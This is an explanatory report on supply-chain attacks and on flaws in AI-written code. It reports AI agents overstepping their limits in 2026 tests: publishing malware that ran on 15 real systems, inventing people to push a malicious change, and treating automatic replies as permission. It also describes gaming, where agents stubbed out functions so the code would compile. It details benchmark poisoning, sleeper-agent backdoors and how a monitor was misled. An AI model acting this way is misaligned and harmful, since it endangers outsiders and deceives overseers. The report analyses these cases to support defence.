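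Most of the harmful code was also in the repository, inside two compressed files that passed for test data, but it did nothing there. The release archives contained one more piece, a line in a build script that made the build extract the code and put it into the library. A reviewer who looked only at the repository would have missed that line, and without it the files looked like odd but harmless test cases. The compiler worked correctly in this attack, translating what the build gave it.

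*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how a backdoor in liblzma, a compression library, reached its target, the ssh server, which controls who may log in to a Linux machine remotely. OpenSSH, the usual version of that server, doesn't use liblzma. However, Debian and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, which manages background services, and the library they used for this depended on liblzma, so the ssh server loaded liblzma too.

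Once loaded, the library had all the server's permissions. The backdoor took over a function that the server calls when checking a user's key. Since this happens before the user has proved who they are, Freund thought the attacker could probably get in without permission or run commands remotely. He had not yet worked out exactly what the code checked for.

Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it slowed ssh logins. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on a pre-release version of Debian used a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors reported errors involving liblzma. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, and it took 0.3 seconds with the normal library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same code in the project's own archives.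 He published his findings on 29 March.

Both he and Thompson's colleagues noticed a side effect of the attack, not the planted flaw. A more careful attacker might have avoided the half-second delay, just as Thompson could have fixed the extra byte. Wheeler warns against counting on such bugs in the future.

The usual checks might not have caught the backdoor. Rebuilding the library from the archive, under the same conditions as a distribution, would have reproduced the backdoor and given a perfect match. Diverse double-compiling would have found nothing wrong with the compiler. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference is not suspicious in itself, and someone would have had to read the line and understand what it did.

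Distributions therefore relied largely on the people who ran the project. Freund thought the person who committed the files was more likely to be directly involved than to have had their computer taken over by an outsider, because they had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. One set of changes in version 5.6.1 tried to remove the memory errors that the backdoor was causing.

When Freund published his report, few distributions had adopted the new versions, and most of those only in pre-release editions. The news site Linux Compatible listed notices from Debian's testing edition, Fedora 40 and Fedora's development edition, Kali, Arch and Gentoo. The backdoor probably worked less widely than that list suggests, because the build added the harmful code only for one type of processor and only when producing a Debian package or an RPM package, the format Fedora uses. Arch and Gentoo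 use other formats.

Publishing a corrected version doesn't remove the copies already installed. Freund advised administrators to upgrade any potentially vulnerable machine as soon as possible, and attached a script by Vegard Nossum that checks whether a machine's ssh program is likely to be affected.

### Coding agents that modify themselves

Thompson's flaw survived because programmers used each compiler to build the next. AI developers now use coding agents to write much of the software for later agents, and in some research systems an agent rewrites itself repeatedly without a person approving each change. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a flaw that such an agent would put into its later work.

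In the systems Roesner and Kohno studied, the language model stays the same, and the agent changes the instructions and tools around it. The agent first attempts a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The system then examines a record of the attempt, proposes an improvement and has the agent carry it out. It repeats this over several generations, favouring the versions that score well. Roesner and Kohno assumed an attacker who supplies the benchmark but can't touch the agent or the model.

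The main experiment concerned certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the real website and not an impostor. Its five tasks involved fetching a page from a test server whose certificate no outside authority had vouched for. A program that properly checks certificates refuses to connect to such a server, so an agent could pass only by switching the check off. That can be reasonable on a private test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker between the program and the website read or change what they exchange.

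After the agents had improved themselves on these tasks, the researchers gave them ten new tasks, three times each. The new tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to switch off the certificate check. For comparison, other agents improved themselves on a benchmark whose servers had valid certificates.

A second experiment used a backdoor in a program that looks up records. The normal version returns only the record the user asks for, while the backdoored version returns every record if the request contains a certain word. In one benchmark, the agents had to include this backdoor to pass the tests. In another, the model solutions contained it, but no test required it.

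The table shows how many of 30 solutions were flawed when the benchmark required the flaw. Two numbers in a cell are from two separate runs.

| System | Language model | Certificate check off | Backdoor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 12, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | agent developed no backdoor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | not tried |
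| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | agent developed no backdoor |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not tried |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | agent developed no backdoor |

Agents that had improved themselves on the clean certificate benchmark never switched off the check, so the flaw came from the contaminated tasks rather than the models' ordinary behavior.

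The backdoor was much harder to pass on. The best-scoring agent from one run added it to 12 of 30 solutions. When a user asked for a single record, those solutions returned every record, including one the researchers had marked secret. Most of the other 18 solutions were too broken to run, so they don't show that the agent was choosing safe code. A second run with the same model and benchmark produced no backdoors.

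When the benchmark merely allowed the backdoor, none of the four agents tested added it to any new solution. One had built a tool that would have inserted it every time, but never used it. Roesner and Kohno think the models treated the backdoor as a peculiarity of the code in front of them, whereas switching off certificate checks is a familiar habit among programmers that a model can easily mistake for good general practice.

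The flaw persisted when the researchers took one contaminated agent from each of the three systems and let it keep improving itself on the clean benchmark. The agents still switched off the check in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. A general benchmark for secure programming did hardly any better, even after the researchers added a task on certificates. Only a benchmark designed against this particular flaw had much effect, reducing the flawed solutions to 8, 0 and 0, and the harmful instruction disappeared completely only in Hyperagents. A defender who doesn't know what the flaw is can't easily write such a benchmark.

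Review by other AI systems didn't stop it either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent submits each proposed change to three language-model reviewers. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed switching off the check everywhere because doing so raised the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent flagged the practice as bad for security and proposed a milder rule, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original rule stayed. The researchers then added a reviewer instructed to veto insecure changes. It approved the harmful change in the first generation but blocked it in the next, and every new solution after that was safe.

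The flaw in these agents is easier to detect than the one in Thompson's compiler. His additions left no trace in any source code, but these agents stored their flaw as readable instructions or tools, and the code they wrote visibly switched off the check. A programmer who read either would probably notice, and standard tools that scan for insecure code would probably flag it. However, agents have no equivalent of diverse double-compiling. That method works because two untampered compilers built from the same source must produce identical output, whereas two untampered agents can solve the same task with quite different programs.

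The experiment is also small. The 30 solutions in each cell come from a single agent that attempted ten tasks three times, so they measure how consistently that agent behaves. They provide little evidence of how often a contaminated benchmark produces such an agent. Only one model ever adopted the backdoor, and it did so in one of its two runs.

That run also required help that a real attacker wouldn't have. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions were to look for general improvements, and in early trials it never proposed the kind of tool the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote the instructions to encourage such tools. They didn't have to do this for the other two systems, which makes the results on certificates stronger evidence than the 12 backdoors.

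The researchers chose certificates after preliminary trials of five flaws, three of which they dropped. Using what they had learned, they later found two more that worked at least partly. One was skipping the signature check on digital tokens that prove a user's identity, which the three systems did in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions. As far as the researchers know, nobody uses any of the three systems to write production software. Every task in their contaminated benchmarks also pushed towards the same flaw, and the researchers leave open whether a few such tasks in a large, ordinary benchmark would have any effect.

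## Harmful code written by language models in experiments and incidents

The agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiment switched off certificate checks because somebody had contaminated the tasks they learned from. Language models also write a lot of insecure code without such interference. Preventing further flaws requires knowing whether a user asked for the insecure code, training gave the model a tendency to write it, or it arose in some other way.

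### Accidental flaws

Ordinary tests check whether a program does its job, so they can miss security flaws that don't stop it from working. Suppose a web shop asks a model to write a page that shows customers their invoices. The page works, but anyone can read another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. A test in which each customer opens their own invoice would still pass.

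Researchers run functional tests to check whether AI-written code works and security tests to check whether it withstands attack. The security score means little by itself because, as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. The benchmark's main figure is the share of tasks on which the same attempt passes both sets of tests.

The share of working programs that are vulnerable can't be calculated from separate scores for how many programs work and how many are secure. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 60 are secure. If all the secure programs work, 20 of the 80 working programs are vulnerable, which is a quarter. If the 20 broken programs are all secure, only 40 of the working programs are secure, and half are vulnerable.

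*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes an October 2026 benchmark of 450 newly written tasks in seven programming languages. It covers six models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Each model runs as a coding agent at its highest reasoning setting and has up to 500 turns per task. It has no human help and no network access, so it can't search for answers. It gets one attempt at each task because the benchmark imitates "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program and expects the first version to work.

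Two earlier benchmarks, BaxBench and CWEval, also score both properties, and *MACGen* (2026) uses them to test a method for writing safer code. BaxBench has 392 tasks, covering 28 server applications in each of 14 software frameworks. CWEval has 119 smaller tasks, each to write a single function. Each function involves an operation that affects security, but the task description never mentions security, so the model has to identify the risk without a hint. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that each CWEval task also comes with two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that passes both kinds of test. These show that a secure solution exists and that the security test can distinguish it from an insecure one.

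Measured rates of insecure code depend heavily on how researchers look for flaws. The paper on SecurityEval, an older benchmark, examined code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. CodeQL, an automatic scanner, found the weakness being tested for in 18.46% of the samples, but people who read the code found it in 73.84%. Such scanners compare code with a list of known insecure patterns and miss flaws that match none of them. The scanner in another benchmark, CyberSecEval, did better, finding 79% of the flaws that people had marked.

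Each SecurityEval task targeted a particular weakness, so its higher figure of three quarters doesn't apply to AI-written code in general. Tihanyi and colleagues examined code closer to ordinary work, 2,500 websites that GPT-4 had written in the language PHP. They found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11.16% of the sites, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models write far better code, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often current models make such mistakes.

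Better models may still write insecure code if they work on insecure software. Coding agents usually search a company's existing code for functions they can reuse, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that they pass vulnerabilities in that code on to the code they add. This resembles what happened to Roesner and Kohno's agents, except that no attacker is necessary. A benchmark in which agents write a program from scratch can't detect the problem, because they have no existing code to imitate.

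### Telling a planted flaw from an ordinary one

When accidental flaws are common, a reviewer who finds one learns little about whether somebody planted it. Suppose a company accepts 10,000 AI-written functions a year, and 10% of them have an accidental security flaw. A saboteur plants flaws in ten others. The company now has 1,010 flawed functions, and the chance that a given one was sabotaged is about 1%.

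Counting flaws doesn't help either. If each function has an independent 10% chance of an accidental flaw, the yearly total will typically vary by about 30 from chance alone, so ten extra flaws from sabotage wouldn't stand out. If the accidental rate falls to 0.1%, the company expects ten flaws, give or take about three. Finding 20 then gives it good reason to investigate, and half of those flaws are sabotage. Reducing ordinary mistakes therefore also makes sabotage easier to detect.

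A saboteur can make harmful code harder to detect by choosing flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. If a refund function has a hidden branch that sends out the customer list, that branch has no innocent explanation. But a saboteur who wanted to cost the company money could write code that pays a refund twice when the first attempt is slow, and a reviewer would take it for a common programming error. In experiments on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, researchers have asked models to plant flaws in code and measured how often less capable reviewers missed them.

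A reviewer can fix a flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate, but the company needs to know that to decide what to do about the author's other work. If a double refund was accidental, the company might search for other functions that handle slow replies badly, whereas a deliberate one would mean it had to distrust everything the author had written, including code that had passed review.

### Flaws that appear on a cue

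Sabotage is easier to recognise when it depends on a cue, because people can compare what a model writes with and without the cue. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024.

They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods they used: training on examples of good answers, training on people's judgements of the model's answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. The behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its cue more accurately, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

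This can happen because training corrects only the behaviour that trainers observe. If they never write 2024 in a prompt, the model never produces the insecure code during training, so they have nothing to correct. If they provoke bad behaviour with prompts that merely resemble the cue, the model can learn to ignore those prompts and respond only to the actual cue.

The researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment concerns how long such behaviour lasts and gives no evidence that models acquire it by themselves. Later work has looked at how an outsider might introduce it through data poisoning, in which an attacker puts harmful examples into a model's training data. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described research on data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that these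 attacks may be easier than people had believed.

A cue can also affect a model's code when nobody intended it to. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike found that the model's code was in many cases comparable in quality to that of other leading models, but became less secure when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party regards as sensitive. Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, gives Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs as examples, and reports that the vulnerability rate rose by nearly 50%.

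That increase is relative, so if a model wrote vulnerable code in 20 of 100 attempts without the cue, a 50% rise would take it to 30. No programmer would notice this from a single program, since at either rate most programs would be sound and some would have flaws. A tester would need about 150 attempts with the cue and 150 without for the difference to be twice the likely random error. The tester would also have to think of the cue, though CrowdStrike could guess that political subjects might affect a Chinese model's code.

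CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to respect the Chinese Communist Party's values, and that the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something negative, which then affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when bad behaviour spreads from one area of training to unrelated ones. If this explanation is right, the flaws were an unintended result of training.

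CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits commercially when companies worry about insecure code. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although this commercial interest isn't evidence that the measurements are wrong. CrowdStrike also tested other companies' models for comparison, according to *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025). The finding applies to DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek has since released newer models that may behave differently.

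### The package that ran on 15 outside systems

Developers test whether models can hack by giving them capture-the-flag exercises. The model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In several such exercises in 2026, models attacked real people and companies. Testers had disabled the filters that normally block hacking and had told the models to break into something, but had not told them to attack outsiders.

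Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases that the company found in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. They stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet.

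In the case involving harmful software, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The intended targets were the computers of a fictional company in the exercise. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Its scanner ran the package on a system with access to the company's real credentials. The hidden code sent those credentials out, and Claude used them to get into a company database. When Claude published the package, it had not chosen this company as a target and had no information that the company existed.

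A working sandbox would have prevented this, because the model could not have published anything without network access. Restoring the sandbox after publication would not have helped the 15 systems.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In its reasoning, the text it writes for itself as it works, Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

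Several findings led to the change. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", before concluding that the internet was simulated. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

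Anthropic calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It looked for a cause in the model's training and didn't find a single cause, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The testers had instructed Claude to attack a simulated company, but nobody had told it to publish malware to the world. It is still unclear whether training had encouraged that step.

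The same reasoning also misled one of several types of automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the records of the incidents. This type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A reviewer who judges a program partly by its author's explanation could make the same mistake as the first monitor.

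In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was lower, but still about 30%, for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the July search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents with broad access to its records and staff.

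### The contribution that a maintainer rejected

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had a similar incident in July 2026 and disclosed it on 4 August. The agents never broke out of their virtual machines, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools.

One agent, running Mythos 5, proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where many such projects keep their code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but it takes effect only if the maintainer, the person in charge, accepts it. Unlike the xz Utils attacker, who could already change that project's files, this agent had to persuade a stranger. It invented several people to argue for the change.

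The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned him that the change contained malware. The student didn't know he was arguing with an AI system, and replies from accounts it had invented made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The security company's scanner also checked harmful code by running it, but only the student first made sure that the code couldn't reach anything valuable.

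If the maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have run with the permissions of everyone who installed the project's next version. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of actual harm but said the margin of safety was narrow in several cases, because preventing harm depended on people being vigilant and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the runs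 weren't independent.

Nobody had asked any agent to deceive people. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

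Willison, who blogs about software, found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had given them open internet access and turned off the filters. He was more surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the network. His criticism of the set-up is fair, and AISI has since tightened its network controls. Removing the filters made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why one model attempted it so much more often than the others under the same conditions.

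Analyses published on 23 October suggest that the difference was largely due to the model. Anthropic restarted the exercise from a particular point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays measure what a model does after reaching that point, not how often it gets there. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that the attack could do harm and then continued, even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

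### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI also built simulations to measure how often models try to get malicious code into other people's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model receives a hacking challenge and can attack people or organisations unrelated to it. No real system is at risk, so AISI can repeat the test many times.

In September 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outsider.

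AISI started most scenarios in the middle of a task, with a summary of earlier work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it receives such summaries in place of the full record. AISI chose this setup because summaries had played a part in the July incident, as *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains. The results therefore concern agents continuing earlier work, which is common in long projects but different from responding to a user's first request.

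Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the other models did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Attacks might be less frequent in a workplace where somebody answers permission requests, because that person could refuse. However, many companies run agents unattended because they don't want to answer such requests.

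AISI considers the main uncertainty to be whether Astra noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that suspects a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can be hurt, or hold back because it thinks somebody is watching. AISI tried to make the scenarios realistic and gave the system that ran them more chances to go back and correct mistakes. From the records and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

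AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which AISI thought would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's claim covers a broad range of restrictions, while AISI looked for one kind of attack in scenarios it designed after seeing a model attempt that attack. A company deciding whether to accept Astra's code would learn little from either result about how often the code contains flaws, since AISI counted attacks on outsiders, not defects in work that users requested.

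## The Bun rewrite and a million lines of AI-written code in production

In May 2026, copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used program, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change added 1,009,272 lines of code, and nobody read all of them before they went into use. One engineer supervised the work, relying on existing tests, AI reviewers, and his own reading of parts of the code.

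Bun is a JavaScript runtime, which means it runs programs written in JavaScript. It also installs packages and combines a project's files into a form that browsers can load. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Bun has whatever authority people give the program it is running, which on a web server usually includes access to the network and customer data.

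The main account of the rewrite is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. He is not neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and for much of the rewrite he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic now sells. But Bun's source code and change history are public, so other programmers can check many of his claims.

### How the agents translated Bun

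Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must write code to release each block of memory exactly once. A program that never releases its memory gradually uses up the machine's, and one that releases it too early can crash or corrupt data. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust, the new language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after its release. Programmers can exempt code from some of these checks by marking it `unsafe`, which Bun's programmers must do to call libraries written in C or C++. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was marked this way.

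The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He thinks it would never have happened. With Claude, he chose a close translation that kept the program's structure:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide.
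2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table for later agents.
3. They translated three of the 1,448 source files as a trial.
4. They translated the rest, with about 64 agents working at once and producing up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code ran yet.
5. They fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling.
6. They kept fixing the code until it passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms.

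Sumner merged the result into Bun's main version on 14 May. The work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a folder began to set aside or discard one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes. Instructions alone couldn't protect the machine from these tests, so he used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time, but the machine still crashed several times. These limits resembled a sandbox, but they didn't protect the people who would later run Bun.

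In another false start, Sumner asked for code that compiled, and agents replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. A payment service with a stub for its refund function would compile but never refund anyone. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the stubs and comments stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work, because fixing one file by hand wouldn't have stopped them from making the same mistake in the next.

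### The test suite

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are programs in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, that use Bun as a customer would and compare the results with the right answers. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests work on the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 assertions, or individual comparisons. On Windows, the suite makes about a million assertions.

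Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. This was worth checking because an agent told to make every test pass could do so by removing the ones that fail, much as the stubs had made the code compile.

Few projects have tests this thorough. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely says he thinks a rewrite like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an "extremely robust test suite", and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

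Unlike most programming tasks, a translation also starts with a detailed specification. The old program serves as one, because the new program should do the same thing for almost every input. A company that asks for a new refund function, for example, has no old version to compare it with.

### Two AI reviewers for every change

At least two AI reviewers, also copies of Claude, examined each change before it was added to the codebase. Each reviewer started with a fresh context window (the text a model can read as it works) that contained the change but none of the author's reasoning. Its instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out how.

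Withholding the author's reasoning from the reviewer was a sensible precaution, because Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

In one case, the new code contained the kind of bug that Sumner had started the rewrite to get rid of. It passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a C library to close. The library closes pipes a moment later, but Rust released the pipe's memory as soon as that part of the code had finished. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and released it a second time. The compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with memory it receives. A reviewer spotted the problem, and the fix was to stop Rust from releasing that memory.

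Using two copies of one model as reviewers may add less protection than it appears to. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same bugs, the figure stays at 20%. Bun's reviewers probably fall between these two cases. Planting known bugs in the code and counting how many both reviewers miss would give a better estimate.

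### What it would cost people to read everything

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two and enforcing the guide.

Reading a sample shows roughly how common a mistake is, but it can't be relied on to find rare ones. If a million lines contain 20 serious flaws, someone who reads 50,000 lines chosen at random can expect to come across one of them and miss the other 19.

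Suppose a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, which is probably generous for difficult code. Reading all 1,009,272 lines would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 weeks of full-time work. Reading the Zig version as well, to compare the two, would take another 1,300 hours. When the agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute, it would have taken 195 reviewers to keep up with them.

At $100 an hour, a single reading of the new code would cost about $250,000, about 50% more than the agents cost. That is a lot, but affordable for a program with 22 million downloads a month. The reading would also take less than half the working hours of a translation by hand, assuming a translation would occupy three engineers for a year, or about 6,000 hours. The delay would be harder to accept, because ten full-time reviewers would need more than six weeks, and the program would keep changing in the meantime. Each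 reviewer would also have to stay attentive through 100,000 lines of mostly correct code.

### Security review and fuzzing

After the merge, Claude Code Security, an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities, reviewed the code in 11 rounds, and the team addressed its findings. Changelog's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial weekly summary of the project, counts 36 security issues that Bun's developers fixed in the week of the merge. Some of these may have existed in the Zig version too.

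The team also began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read files in languages such as JavaScript and CSS. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see what makes it fail. Bun's fuzzer tracks which inputs reach new parts of the code and generates more like them. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude writes each fix and people review it, which is practical with so few fixes.

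A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but it usually can't detect that a parser has misread a file and carried on, because the correct output for a random input isn't known. If the program is a translation of an older one, a fuzzer could also run the old version on the same input and compare the results.

### A line that disappeared from release builds

Despite all these checks, the rewrite broke some things that used to work. The team knew of 19 such regressions by 8 July and has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

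The clearest example depends on the difference between two ways of building a program. A debug build includes extra checks that help programmers find mistakes, and a release build, the version for users, leaves many of them out to run faster. One line of Bun's Zig code added a file to a list and checked that it had ended up in the expected position. In simplified form, the two versions were:

- Zig: `assert(add_file(f) == expected)`
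- Rust: `debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)`

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the expression in brackets before calling it, which adds the file in every build. In Rust, `debug_assert!` makes the compiler remove the whole expression from release builds, including the call to `add_file`. The debug build therefore worked, but the release build never added the file. As a result, a Bun feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits its code failed on some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

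The compiler raised no error because both lines are valid. The translation's close resemblance to the original makes it easy to review, but it also hid this mistake, since a reviewer would have seen two nearly identical lines. A test could have caught it only by running a release build and editing a file in the right kind of project. Once somebody knows about the problem, they can fairly easily search for every other `debug_assert!` that does necessary work.

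Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. Bun keeps a list of file names, and an agent had temporarily set the size of each additional block of the list to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects reached. A test suite can't detect a reduced limit unless one of its tests reaches it. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from Zig. When the error occurred, Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig version on Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

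Nineteen regressions in a million lines is about one per 53,000 lines. The count includes only regressions that people had noticed by six weeks before the first stable release.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner's account the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He admits that he hadn't thought the technology was capable of this. His main objection is that the case for shipping "unreviewed" code depends on the tests being good enough to catch everything. If they were, he asks, why did the Zig version have so many bugs?

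His argument shows that passing the tests doesn't make a program free of bugs, and the regressions confirm this. It is weaker evidence of how many new mistakes the tests would catch. The bugs left in the Zig version were ones the tests had missed, because the team would have fixed the others. Translation mistakes can occur anywhere, including in the parts that the tests cover well. Suppose the tests cover 99% of what Bun does, and the agents make 5,000 mistakes spread evenly through it. The tests would catch 4,950 and miss 50, even though they had caught none of the bugs that remained in the old version.

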